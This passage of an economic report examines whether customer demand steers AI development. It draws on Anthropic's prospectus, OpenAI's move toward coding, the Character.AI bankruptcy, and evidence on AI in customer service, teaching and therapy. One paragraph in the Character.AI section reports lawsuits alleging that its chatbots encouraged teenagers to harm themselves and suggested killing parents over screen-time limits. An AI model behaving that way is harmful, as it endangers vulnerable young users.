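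The actual estimate was also about two additional commercial products over three years. Firms with data-rich contracts produced more government software as well, so the commercial work did not come at the expense of the police work. Before the contracts, the two groups released software at similar rates. Beraja and colleagues also tested whether more capital, different tasks, a better reputation, easier access to customers or closer ties to local government explained the result, and concluded that none did.

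The number of cameras is only an indirect measure of the data a firm received, and a count of products is a poor measure of their quality. The researchers also used a neural network to sort products by intended customer, and its median accuracy was 72%. If it had often misclassified government software as commercial, the estimate would be too high. But it was very accurate at recognising government software, and the researchers left out products whose customer was unclear.

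Because both groups of firms had a paying customer, the study isolates the effect of what a customer supplies along with payment, in this case data, rather than the effect of price or market size. This supports one part of the flywheel that OpenAI describes, in which serving customers helps a company build better products. But the data improved the same skill for another set of buyers, so the study does not test whether data from coding customers would make a model better at teaching.

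Beraja, Kao and colleagues come closer to measuring demand itself in *AI-tocracy*, another study of Chinese facial recognition. They found that local unrest led governments to buy more of the technology, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. Firms that won the contracts went on to innovate more, for commercial customers as well as for the government. Protests help isolate the effect of demand because they can change what officials want to buy without any advance in AI. But the contracts supplied both money and data, so the extra innovation cannot be credited to spending alone. A government that fears unrest may also care less about price than most companies do, and be more willing to share data that no private customer could provide.

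### General-purpose models

As of late 2026, there appears to be no comparable causal study of the companies that build general-purpose AI models. OpenAI's change of course in 2026 is a single case with no control group.

The methods that worked in other industries are hard to apply to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Hémous and colleagues could compare thousands of machine makers that relied on different countries for their sales, but only a few companies build these models, and they sell to much the same customers around the world. A drug belongs to a recognisable category, whereas one model may serve programmers, pupils and lonely people at once. Patents and drug approvals also give researchers a public record of what firms worked on, and training budgets leave no such record.

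A sudden change in what one group of customers will pay for could still provide a test. If a large country began to fund AI tutoring in all its schools, researchers could compare AI progress in its main language of instruction with progress in other languages, and progress in teaching with progress in other skills. They would need to choose the measures before the funding began. Start-ups that adapt existing models would be easier to study than the laboratories that train them, because there are many more start-ups and they often sell to one industry or country. An estimate based on start-ups would show how demand affects the products built on AI models, but it could miss any effect on how laboratories train the models.

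## What AI companies earn from and which products they cut

The companies that build general-purpose models publish little about their training budgets, but their accounts and product decisions give some idea of whose needs come first. The fullest accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so it is more reliable than an interview or a blog post, although Anthropic still had good reason to present its business attractively.

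### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). An amendment to the IPO filing on 2 November added third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

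Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations. Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had. It therefore had to choose which customers and products to favour.

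Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The investment research firm Sacra, in *Anthropic*, puts their combined spending at $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. On these figures, the average large customer paid about $2.2 million and the average small one about $230. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

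Anthropic gets most of its customer revenue by charging for usage. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, found in the notes to the accounts that usage brought in $13.06 billion in the first half of the year, against $3.22 billion from subscriptions. Charging this way favours agents. Anthropic can bill for everything a model reads and writes during six hours of work on a program, but when a subscriber on a flat monthly plan talks to the model for six hours, Anthropic pays for the computing power and earns nothing extra.

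Anthropic records the cost of serving free Claude users as a marketing expense. It hopes that they will start paying or, better still, persuade their employers to. Much of its growth has come from software developers who tried Claude themselves and then recommended it at work.

极客公园 reports that Anthropic also told investors it organises its research priorities, product plans and sales teams around business use. This is unusually direct evidence that paying customers influence what a laboratory works on, but it does not show how much of its training budget Anthropic spends on their needs. "Business use" covers customer service and sales as well as code.

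### The twentyfold gap

Programmers seem to bring Anthropic much more revenue than other office workers do, based on spending figures in the prospectus. In the third quarter of 2026, people on the Claude Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, while some Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much.

In 极客公园's account, the comparison is between the average person who does not use Claude Code and the heaviest 5% of those who do. A summary at the top of the article applies the gap to Claude Code users in general, which is a much stronger claim.

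If the average non-coder spends $70 a month, the heaviest 5% of Claude Code users spend about $1,400 each. Their spending alone would bring the average across all Claude Code users to $70, the same as for non-coders. The other 95% also spend something, so the real average is higher, but the published comparison does not show by how much.

A small group of programmers can be very valuable, but whether they are worth more than office workers as a market depends on how many people are in each group. If all 1.69 million American software developers used Claude Code, the heaviest 5% would be about 84,000 people. It would take 1.7 million office workers paying $70 a month to match their spending, and the United States has 2.6 million customer service representatives alone. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to look beyond programmers, even if each new customer spends much less.

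### From Claude Code to Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Eleven months later it released Cowork, an agent for office work that reads files, operates other applications and carries out multi-step tasks. Like Claude Code, Cowork writes and runs code, but it hides the code from the user. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chatbot, so that a user can start with a question and then hand over a whole task. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes the company's claim that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point".

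That comparison favours Cowork, because Anthropic had far more customers in January 2026 than in February 2025. How people used Claude Code is better evidence of demand. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the share spent on fixing bugs fell by nearly half over seven months. Users increasingly had the agent do other parts of their jobs, including deploying software, analysing data and writing documents that contained no code. Cowork gave the same abilities to people who don't use a terminal.

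One would expect this order if skills transfer from coding to office work. Anthropic did not need a separate research programme for each office job before it could sell to office workers. One would also expect it if agents spread along workflows, from tasks they already do to adjacent ones.

Office work, however, may not be as good a market as programming. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, argues that programmers are unusually enthusiastic customers and that cheaper software leads companies to build more of it. If AI halves the cost of a program and a company orders three times as many, its spending on software rises by half. An insurer that can process claims faster still has the same number of claims, so its spending on processing them can only fall, and Anthropic must take its revenue out of the savings.

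Knowledge workers produce more than $40 trillion of economic value each year, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion, or 0.17% of that. Lorica notes that the value of the work differs from the revenue available to AI companies, and calls Cowork an important test of whether demand will spread.

A developer that enters new markets can also find itself competing with its own customers. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which sells AI for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a legal product. Losing such business offsets some of what the developer earns in the new market.

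### Three measures of the coding business

Commentators describe Anthropic as a coding company on the strength of several figures that measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from Claude Code | Above $2.5 billion a year in February 2026 | Coding tools that other companies build on Claude |
| Coding as a share of all paid usage | No figure for the whole business | |
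| Businesses as a share of revenue | About 80% in mid-2026 | Whether the businesses use Claude for code |

Claude Code's revenue includes personal subscriptions from freelance programmers, which don't count as revenue from businesses. Revenue from businesses includes customers who use Claude for work other than coding, such as an insurer that has it read accident reports.

Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* cites a run rate of $2.5 billion for Claude Code, meaning its revenue over a short recent period scaled up to a full year. That was about 18% of the $14 billion total run rate Anthropic gave when it announced a funding round in February. Measured against the company's first-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion, or about $19 billion a year, the share was 13%. Anthropic's total run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to *Anthropic Files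 For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026).

Neither percentage covers all of Anthropic's coding revenue. Companies such as the code editor maker Cursor have also paid to use Claude in their own products, and that revenue does not count as Claude Code's. The investment blog InterCapital describes software engineering as the largest use among Anthropic's customers but gives no percentage. Nearly half of the tool calls by customers' own agents were for software engineering, but the share of calls is a poor guide to revenue because a long call can cost hundreds of times as much as a short one.

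PitchBook (2026) reports that Claude Code has a 54% share of enterprise coding. This is Anthropic's share of the market for coding tools, and it doesn't show how much of Anthropic's business comes from coding.

Several analysts estimate that businesses account for about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Usage-based charges also made up about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. The two categories overlap but are not the same, because subscriptions include business plans and individual developers can pay by usage.

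### Sales that follow the latest model

Anthropic's accounts also contain evidence that capability drives revenue. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Customers abandon older models within months, so each quarter's sales depend heavily on how good the newest model is.

The slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter fits this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it partly to a run of models that users disliked while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. According to Sacra, many companies use both suppliers and move work between them as new releases come out. Anthropic's growth could therefore have slowed even if overall demand for coding agents had not weakened.

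Because revenue reacts this quickly to quality, it is harder to argue that revenue came before the capability. Anthropic built Claude Code before the product had any sales, so it must have done so because it expected them, because other companies were already paying to use Claude for coding, or because its own engineers wanted it. Once a product is selling, however, the same sensitivity strengthens the incentive to keep improving it, since a laboratory that neglects coding for six months can expect lower revenue in its next accounts.

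Competition has also begun to lower prices, as the models of induced innovation would predict for work that buyers can easily check. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, and the increase would have been about a tenth larger without the cuts and discounts. Anthropic also told investors that Opus 5.5 lowered customers' cost per task by roughly 40% compared with Opus 5.

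Some buyers doubt that they are getting their money's worth. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 40% of nearly 1,000 companies said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when the article appeared, so these doubts had not yet stopped companies from spending more. The doubts could still lead them to cut back if part of the spending is experimental.

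### What people do with ChatGPT and what earns money

OpenAI has the opposite problem to Anthropic, with many users who mostly pay nothing. In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but only 50 million paying consumer subscribers, or 5.6%, according to *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* by the programmer Simon Willison. By August ChatGPT had passed 1 billion weekly users.

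*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, is the best account of what consumers use ChatGPT for. The study, which used data from OpenAI, sorted messages from consumer accounts with automatic classifiers, without any person reading them. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Most conversations were about practical advice, information or writing. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up about 10% of messages, and computer programming only 4.2%.

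The study excluded business accounts and developers who access the models through their own software. Much of the coding happens there, so the study understates coding's share of the total use of OpenAI's models. Among consumers, teaching was more than twice as common as programming, but the products OpenAI has since prioritized don't reflect this.

Willison argues that popularity is not enough to pay for AI infrastructure. To cover $1 trillion of it over four years, a company charging $10 to $20 a month would need between 1 and 2 billion subscribers. At $200 a month, which some companies already pay for each employee who uses an agent, it would need about 100 million. He concludes that coding agents, and the general-purpose agents that grew out of them, are finally products that the market will pay for.

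Mowery and Rosenberg insisted on distinguishing need from demand, and the distinction applies to AI products. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT to explain or teach something, but most would not pay $20 a month for it, let alone $200. An employer will pay $200 a month for a tool that saves a programmer a few hours, because those hours cost more than that.

OpenAI's revenue has depended more on consumers than Anthropic's. When it announced a funding round in March 2026, OpenAI reported revenue of about $2 billion a month. More than 40% came from businesses, and the company expected business revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of the year. Consumer subscriptions made up most of the rest. Fifty million subscribers paying $10 to $20 a month would bring in $500 million to $1 billion monthly, which is consistent with that split after adding revenue from more expensive plans.

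OpenAI had begun to test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, its cheapest paid plan, and it reported that within weeks the trial was earning at a rate of $100 million a year. That was only about 0.4% of revenue, but advertising could change incentives more than its size suggests, because it earns money from ordinary conversation with people who will never subscribe. A company that depends on advertising has a reason to make its model entertaining and pleasant to talk to. Anthropic has given up that source of income. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising business in the prospectus, and the company ran a Super Bowl campaign in February promising to keep Claude free of advertisements.

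### OpenAI's change of course

In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, warned staff against "side quests" and asked them to focus on coding and business users. Later that month OpenAI announced that it would end its video app, Sora, and moved computing power to coding and business tools. These decisions followed several months of rapid growth at Anthropic.

| Date | Event |
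|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | OpenAI releases its first Codex coding agents, two months or more after Claude Code |
| November 2025 | Claude Code's run rate reaches $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | Anthropic's total run rate reaches $9 billion |
| February 2026 | Claude Code's run rate passes $2.5 billion; ChatGPT has 50 million paying consumers among more than 900 million weekly users |
| March 2026 | Simo warns against side quests; OpenAI announces the end of Sora and moves computing power to coding and business tools |
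| Late May 2026 | Anthropic's total run rate reaches $47 billion |
| June 2026 | Anthropic files confidentially for a share sale while OpenAI prepares its own filing |
| October 2026 | Anthropic publishes its prospectus; observers expect OpenAI to sell shares in 2027 |

The timing is consistent with demand having caused the change. OpenAI could see Anthropic, a smaller rival, earning billions from a kind of product OpenAI also made, while most of OpenAI's own users paid nothing. But by then OpenAI had been selling coding agents for almost a year, and it had trained models to program long before that. Anthropic's success can therefore explain, at most, why OpenAI gave coding priority over other products.

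A shortage of computing power is another possible explanation for why OpenAI cut Sora. Making video takes a great deal of computing power, and Brockman has said that OpenAI is short of it. With plenty of chips, OpenAI might well have kept Sora. But coding agents also need a lot of computing power, and OpenAI gave them more. The shortage explains why OpenAI had to cut something, but its choice of Sora depended on how much the same chips could earn in other products.

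In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing power, including the power it used to train new models. A video app that most people use for free would have to earn a great deal from advertising or subscriptions to come close to that ratio. When chips are scarce, demand matters more, because a product that loses money also takes computing capacity away from one that makes money.

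OpenAI's plans to go public could also explain the cuts. A company about to publish its accounts wants smaller losses and a business that is easy for investors to understand. Axios linked the end of Sora to a possible IPO, and by June OpenAI was preparing to file for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

The share sale has since been delayed, which provides a weak test of whether the cuts were mainly meant to impress investors. If they were, the delay should have eased the pressure and given neglected products a chance to return. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in October that the sale was now expected in 2027 and that OpenAI was still moving towards work products, combining its Codex agent with ChatGPT and a newer product called ChatGPT Work. The test is weak because a company that expects to list within a year or so still has to think about its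 accounts. Investors also care about coding largely because they expect customers to pay for it, so their influence may speed up the response to demand but is hard to see as a fully separate cause.

Sora's technology probably counted against it too. It used a diffusion model, which makes a video by gradually removing noise, and OpenAI built and trained it separately from the language models behind ChatGPT and Codex. Better language models help with code, office work and conversation at once, while progress in video did much less for the rest of the company. OpenAI might therefore have chosen to use its chips for language models even if Sora had decent sales.

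Demand therefore seems to best explain what OpenAI favoured, and scarcity seems to best explain why it had to decide in March. OpenAI still kept the free version of ChatGPT, which costs money to run for hundreds of millions of people but supplies future subscribers, an audience for advertisers and constant information about what users want.

OpenAI set the Sora app to close in April and developers' access to end in September, but it kept the Sora research team and directed it towards simulating the physical world, which could help to train robots. A company that stops selling a product may therefore still be developing some of the capability behind it. In this case the work moved from entertainment, where few people were paying, to a market that hardly existed yet but might become very large.

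Anthropic had fewer products to cut. eMarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* notes that the company had declined to build image generators, AI browsers or shopping tools, and predicts that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. Anthropic chose business customers and coding before it had large revenues to protect, so its current income cannot fully explain its priorities.

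### Google, Meta, xAI and Moonshot

Google has had less need to choose between products. It can put its Gemini models into its search engine, office software, phones and browser, and it designs its own chips, which Sacra expects to make the models cheaper to run. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, and Google also competes in coding with a tool called Antigravity. It also profits when Anthropic, a competitor in coding, does well, because it owns part of Anthropic, which has committed to spending about $121 billion on Google's cloud.

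Google has enough money and computing power to develop conversation, video and coding at the same time, so its product list gives little evidence of which of them customers value most. If all the large developers were in Google's position, demand would have less influence on which capabilities are developed first.

Meta is a clearer exception to the pattern of putting coding and business tools first. It earns nearly all its revenue from advertising on apps such as Facebook and Instagram, so it gains when people spend more time on them. In September 2025 it launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-made videos, a few days before OpenAI launched the Sora app. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, contrasted other companies' hopes of automating all valuable work with an AI that helps people pursue their own goals.

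Meta's choices still fit the theory of induced innovation once we consider who pays. Advertisers pay for the attention of people scrolling through videos, while employers pay for finished work, so two companies with equally good researchers can have sound commercial reasons to develop different AI capabilities. OpenAI had almost no advertising business when it closed its video app, while Meta had one of the largest in the world when it entered the same market.

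xAI, the company Elon Musk founded and SpaceX now owns, is harder to place. It released animated companions in July 2025, a month before it released a model designed specially for coding agents. Companions were cheap to build on a model it already had, so their early arrival does not mean that xAI thought they would earn more. SpaceX has since become one of Anthropic's suppliers of computing power, as Tully reports. Chips that it rents to Anthropic are not available for its own models, which suggests that SpaceX expected to earn more, or to take less risk, by supplying a rival with proven demand than by using all of its capacity itself.

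Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, became known for a consumer chatbot called Kimi and then turned to models for agents and coding, much as American companies did. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, competes on long tasks and reasoning. Moonshot departs from the American pattern by publishing its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so other companies can run and adapt them. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and American firms such as Fireworks run K3 on their own computers and sell access to it.

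Moonshot also sells access to its models, but because others can run them too, it keeps a smaller share of the value they create. On the simple score for choosing a capability, this low appropriability should make coding less attractive. Several other motives could explain the choice. Coding results are easy to compare, so good ones win attention and customers abroad, and developers who adopt a free model may later pay its maker for a better one. Coding is also relatively easy to train by trial and error, wherever a company is based. Moonshot's priorities are therefore weaker evidence of demand's influence than Anthropic's, even though the two companies make similar products.

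## The market for companionship, care, teaching and customer service

Interpersonal services could still be an early market for AI, even though OpenAI and Anthropic have put coding and office work first. Employers pay for customer service, users and advertisers pay for companionship, schools and families pay for teaching, and insurers and governments pay for much of the therapy and care. These payers differ greatly in what they can afford, what they can check about the service, and how much a mistake would harm them.

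### Customer service

An AI support agent reads a customer's message and looks up the order or the company's policy. It answers, takes an action such as issuing a refund, or passes the case to a person. Intercom, which makes support software, launched an agent called Fin in 2023 and charged $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolved. An American customer service representative earns about $22.40 an hour on average, so a case that takes ten minutes costs $3.73 in wages. On these figures, Intercom would collect about 27% of the wages an employer saved, well above the 10% used in the score for choosing capabilities. If a seller rents its model from a laboratory, though, the laboratory receives only part of the $0.99.

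Sierra, a start-up that sells similar agents, announced in November 2025 that its annual revenue run rate had reached $100 million, less than two years after its launch. Claude Code's run rate reached $1 billion the same month, within a year of its release. The comparison is rough because both products have competitors, but their run rates differ by a factor of ten, while the two occupations' wage bills differ by a factor of about two.

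Customer service is the easiest of these markets to measure. Each case has a beginning and an end, companies already know what it costs to handle one, and a customer with an unsolved problem usually comes back within days. Sellers can therefore charge by result. A tutor paid that way would have to wait for the exam. However, Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more, so someone who gives up in frustration can be counted the same as someone who got an answer.

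Companies report that AI handles a large share of customer service inquiries. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) describes Billie, a chatbot introduced by IKEA in 2021 that was resolving about 47% of customers' inquiries within two years. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. A year later Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began hiring people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia also reversed 45 job cuts in 2025. It had justified the cuts by citing the success of a new voice bot, but its staff union said that calls were increasing.

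Both reversals are evidence against replacing a whole department with AI, but much weaker evidence against AI support itself, which Klarna continued to use. A high resolution rate can also make the savings look larger than they are. Suppose 67 of every 100 cases are simple and take a person five minutes each, and the other 33 take 20 minutes each. An AI agent that resolves all the simple cases handles 67% of the total but saves only 34% of the working time. The remaining staff also have a harder job, because they see only the cases the software could not solve.

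According to Wong, IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants, and the new service brought in about €1.3 billion. Some of those customers would presumably have bought furniture anyway, so IKEA gained less than that.

Mistakes in customer service usually cost companies little. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot told people, and ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because the chatbot had given wrong information about bereavement fares. A company can budget for errors of that size.

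### Companionship

Companion apps let users hold continuing conversations with invented characters, such as friends, partners or villains. DatingNews, citing the data firm Sensor Tower, reports that Americans spent about 580 million hours on these apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 705 million in what appears to be the same quarter of 2026. They spent 280 million hours on dating and social discovery apps in 2026.

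Revenue is small by comparison but growing quickly. *State of AI Apps 2026* (Ma, 2026) puts companion apps' worldwide mobile revenue at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure three years earlier. Revenue rose about 30% from the previous quarter, the fastest growth of any type of generative AI app, according to Digital Today. ChatGPT alone earned nearly $1.3 billion on mobile in a quarter. Even if all $150 million had come from Americans, they would have paid only about 21 cents for each hour they spent on the apps.

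Much of this use is closer to entertainment than to companionship. DatingNews reports that 12% of the 18- to 24-year-olds in a survey had used a companion app in the previous three months, and that only a third of those users, about 4% of the age group, wanted real companionship from it. A user who wants an exciting story needs a model that can write fiction and stay in character, which is a different skill from helping a lonely person.

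The evidence on whether chatbots reduce loneliness is mixed. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues) found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot eased people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who chose to use a chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Lonelier people may have used it more, but an app could also comfort people each evening and leave them no less lonely after a year.

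### The collapse of Character.AI

Character.AI was one of the best-known companion apps. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, when it raised $150 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", which doesn't establish how much of the damage came from legal and regulatory problems and how much from the business itself.

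Character.ai's chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a sworn account of the company's finances. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) takes the revenue, the loss and the number of users from that account. The computing bill comes from *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (PYMNTS, 2026), and the pay figure comes from *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

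| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions, August 2026 | $2.8m |
| Advertising, August 2026 | $2.5m |
| Computing, average for January–August | $7.0m |
| Salaries and benefits, average for January–August | $2.5m |
| Operating loss, August 2026 | $8–9m |

Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of about two hours a day on it. Each monthly user brought in about 44 cents a month and cost about 58 cents in computing power. The company therefore took in about 76 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, compared with $2.08 for Anthropic in the second quarter.

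The company spent $9.5 million a month on computing and pay alone, $4.2 million more than its August revenue. The other $4 million or so of monthly costs covered everything else, including lawyers and marketing. Even if all of that had gone to lawyers, the company would still have lost about half as much as it did if it had faced no legal trouble. Koebler reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits.

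CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes several lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using Character.ai. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died in 2024, sued the company. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that the court had so far rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's messages. Fortune (2025) describes another suit, which alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a young user in Texas to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

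Starting in October 2025, the company restricted and then ended open-ended chats for users under 18, and lost part of its audience as a result. It settled several of the lawsuits in early 2026, but the Kentucky Attorney General filed a new one in January against the company and its two founders. Founders who might be held personally liable for a product's harms have a strong reason to build something else.

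Rijo reports that the lawsuits and regulators also scared investors away. A company that loses money on every user needs investors until it raises prices or cuts costs. Weak revenue therefore left Character.AI dependent on investors, and legal risk took away money that might have kept it going, though the company might have survived either problem alone. Adams's account is more reliable on the figures than on the causes, because he took over from an earlier chief executive and works for the firm the company proposed as its financial adviser.

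The business was improving in some respects. Monthly subscription revenue had risen from $0.6 million in January 2024, and advertising had grown fivefold in 13 months. According to Bot Mutiny, computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, about twice as much as in 2026. The company made part of this saving when it stopped building its own models and adapted ones that other developers had released openly. This matters for the larger laboratories because a companion company that runs a free model pays nothing to whoever trained it.

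Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the Character.ai app at an auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of the technology. The two bids total about 5% of the 2023 valuation, and the winning bid for the app equals only six months of revenue at August's rate.

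Legal risk probably lowered that price too. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block a sale because users' accounts contained private conversations. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. The company says the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. The court hearing on whether to approve the sale is due on 7 and 8 December.

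### Teaching

Students have already shown that they value AI help with their studies. Chegg charged college students $14.95 a month for help with homework and exams, and Petition describes how ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots drew away Chegg's subscribers. Students could now get help free or through a subscription they used for other things. Most of the benefit went to them, and AI labs must have received little of the revenue Chegg lost.

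Chegg's customers were often buying answers, whereas schools and parents want pupils to learn. Three randomised trials from 2026 suggest that AI tutors do not reliably help pupils do so.

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
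| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | 18 middle schools in Tennessee, using Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Courses with 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google DeepMind equates this gain with more than a year of typical progress, though the company was testing a tutor built on its own model. Pupils who were already stronger gained most. A loss of 0.37 standard deviations would move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

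Supervision may explain the difference. Teachers in Sierra Leone led the sessions, while pupils in Tennessee seldom used the tutor. University students may have let the tutor do work they needed to practise themselves, a risk Catalini and colleagues describe. But the trials also differed in age group, subject and outcome, so nobody can tell from these three results how much supervision mattered.

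A school therefore takes a risk when it buys an AI tutor, because pupils may ignore or misuse it, and the school may not find out until the exams. Families face the same uncertainty with smaller budgets. Khan Academy has sold its AI tutor to families for $4 a month. If a human tutor charges $40 for a weekly one-hour lesson, four lessons cost $160. An AI tutor that worked just as well and sold for $4 a month would bring in only 2.5% of that amount. Families would benefit greatly, but AI laboratories would have much less reason to spend on teaching than the value of the lessons would suggest.

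### Therapy and care

Therapy chatbots have better trial results than one would expect from their sales. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Both groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list.

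The trial does not show that a chatbot can replace a therapist. People in the comparison group were on a waiting list and knew they were getting no treatment, which tends to make any treatment look good by comparison. The researchers also monitored the conversations so they could step in if someone was in danger. The developers had trained Therabot on therapy conversations that experts wrote for the purpose, so a general chatbot might do worse.

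Regulation is a heavier burden for AI therapy than for customer service. Woebot Health, one of the first companies to offer a therapy chatbot, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, said this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of getting approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, although licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work.

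Such rules can protect patients but also delay useful products. An insurer is unlikely to pay for an unapproved treatment, and a start-up may run out of money before it completes the trials needed for approval. Companies can avoid the problem by selling a "wellness" or companion app that makes no medical claims. They then have less reason to show that it works, so the law may discourage well-tested therapy products more than poorly tested substitutes.

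Most of the care that older and disabled people need is physical, so software without a robot can offer little beyond conversation and reminders. In 2022 New York State's Office for the Aging began giving more than 800 older people ElliQ, a talking tabletop device that starts conversations and suggests activities. The state paid because many users could not or would not have bought one themselves. It later reported a 95% reduction in loneliness, but there was no comparison group, so the figure is weak evidence of how much ElliQ contributed.

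### Why buyers may prefer a person

Some people would choose a human teacher or therapist over an AI that was just as good. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that this preference will matter more as AI makes other things cheaper. He expects spending to move towards a "relational sector" that includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, where the human provider is part of what the customer is buying.

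Suppose a household spends $40,000 a year on ordinary goods and $20,000 on services from people. If AI halves the price of the goods, the household can buy the same amount and save $20,000. If it spends half of that on more services from people, those services rise from a third of its budget to half. Imas cites research on past changes of this kind, such as the move from farming to factories and then to services, which found that rising incomes explained more than 75% of the shift and changes in relative prices only about a quarter.

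In experiments with Kristof Madarasz, Imas also found that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that a random group of others could not have it. With Graelin Mandel, he asked people to bid for art prints and varied the number of copies and the role of AI in making them. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44%, but of AI-generated art by only 21%.

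This is good evidence that AI makes a picture seem less exclusive, but weak evidence about care, because few people value a therapist for being exclusive. A more relevant experiment would offer people human and AI therapy sessions of equal quality at different prices, and measure how much more they would pay for the human.

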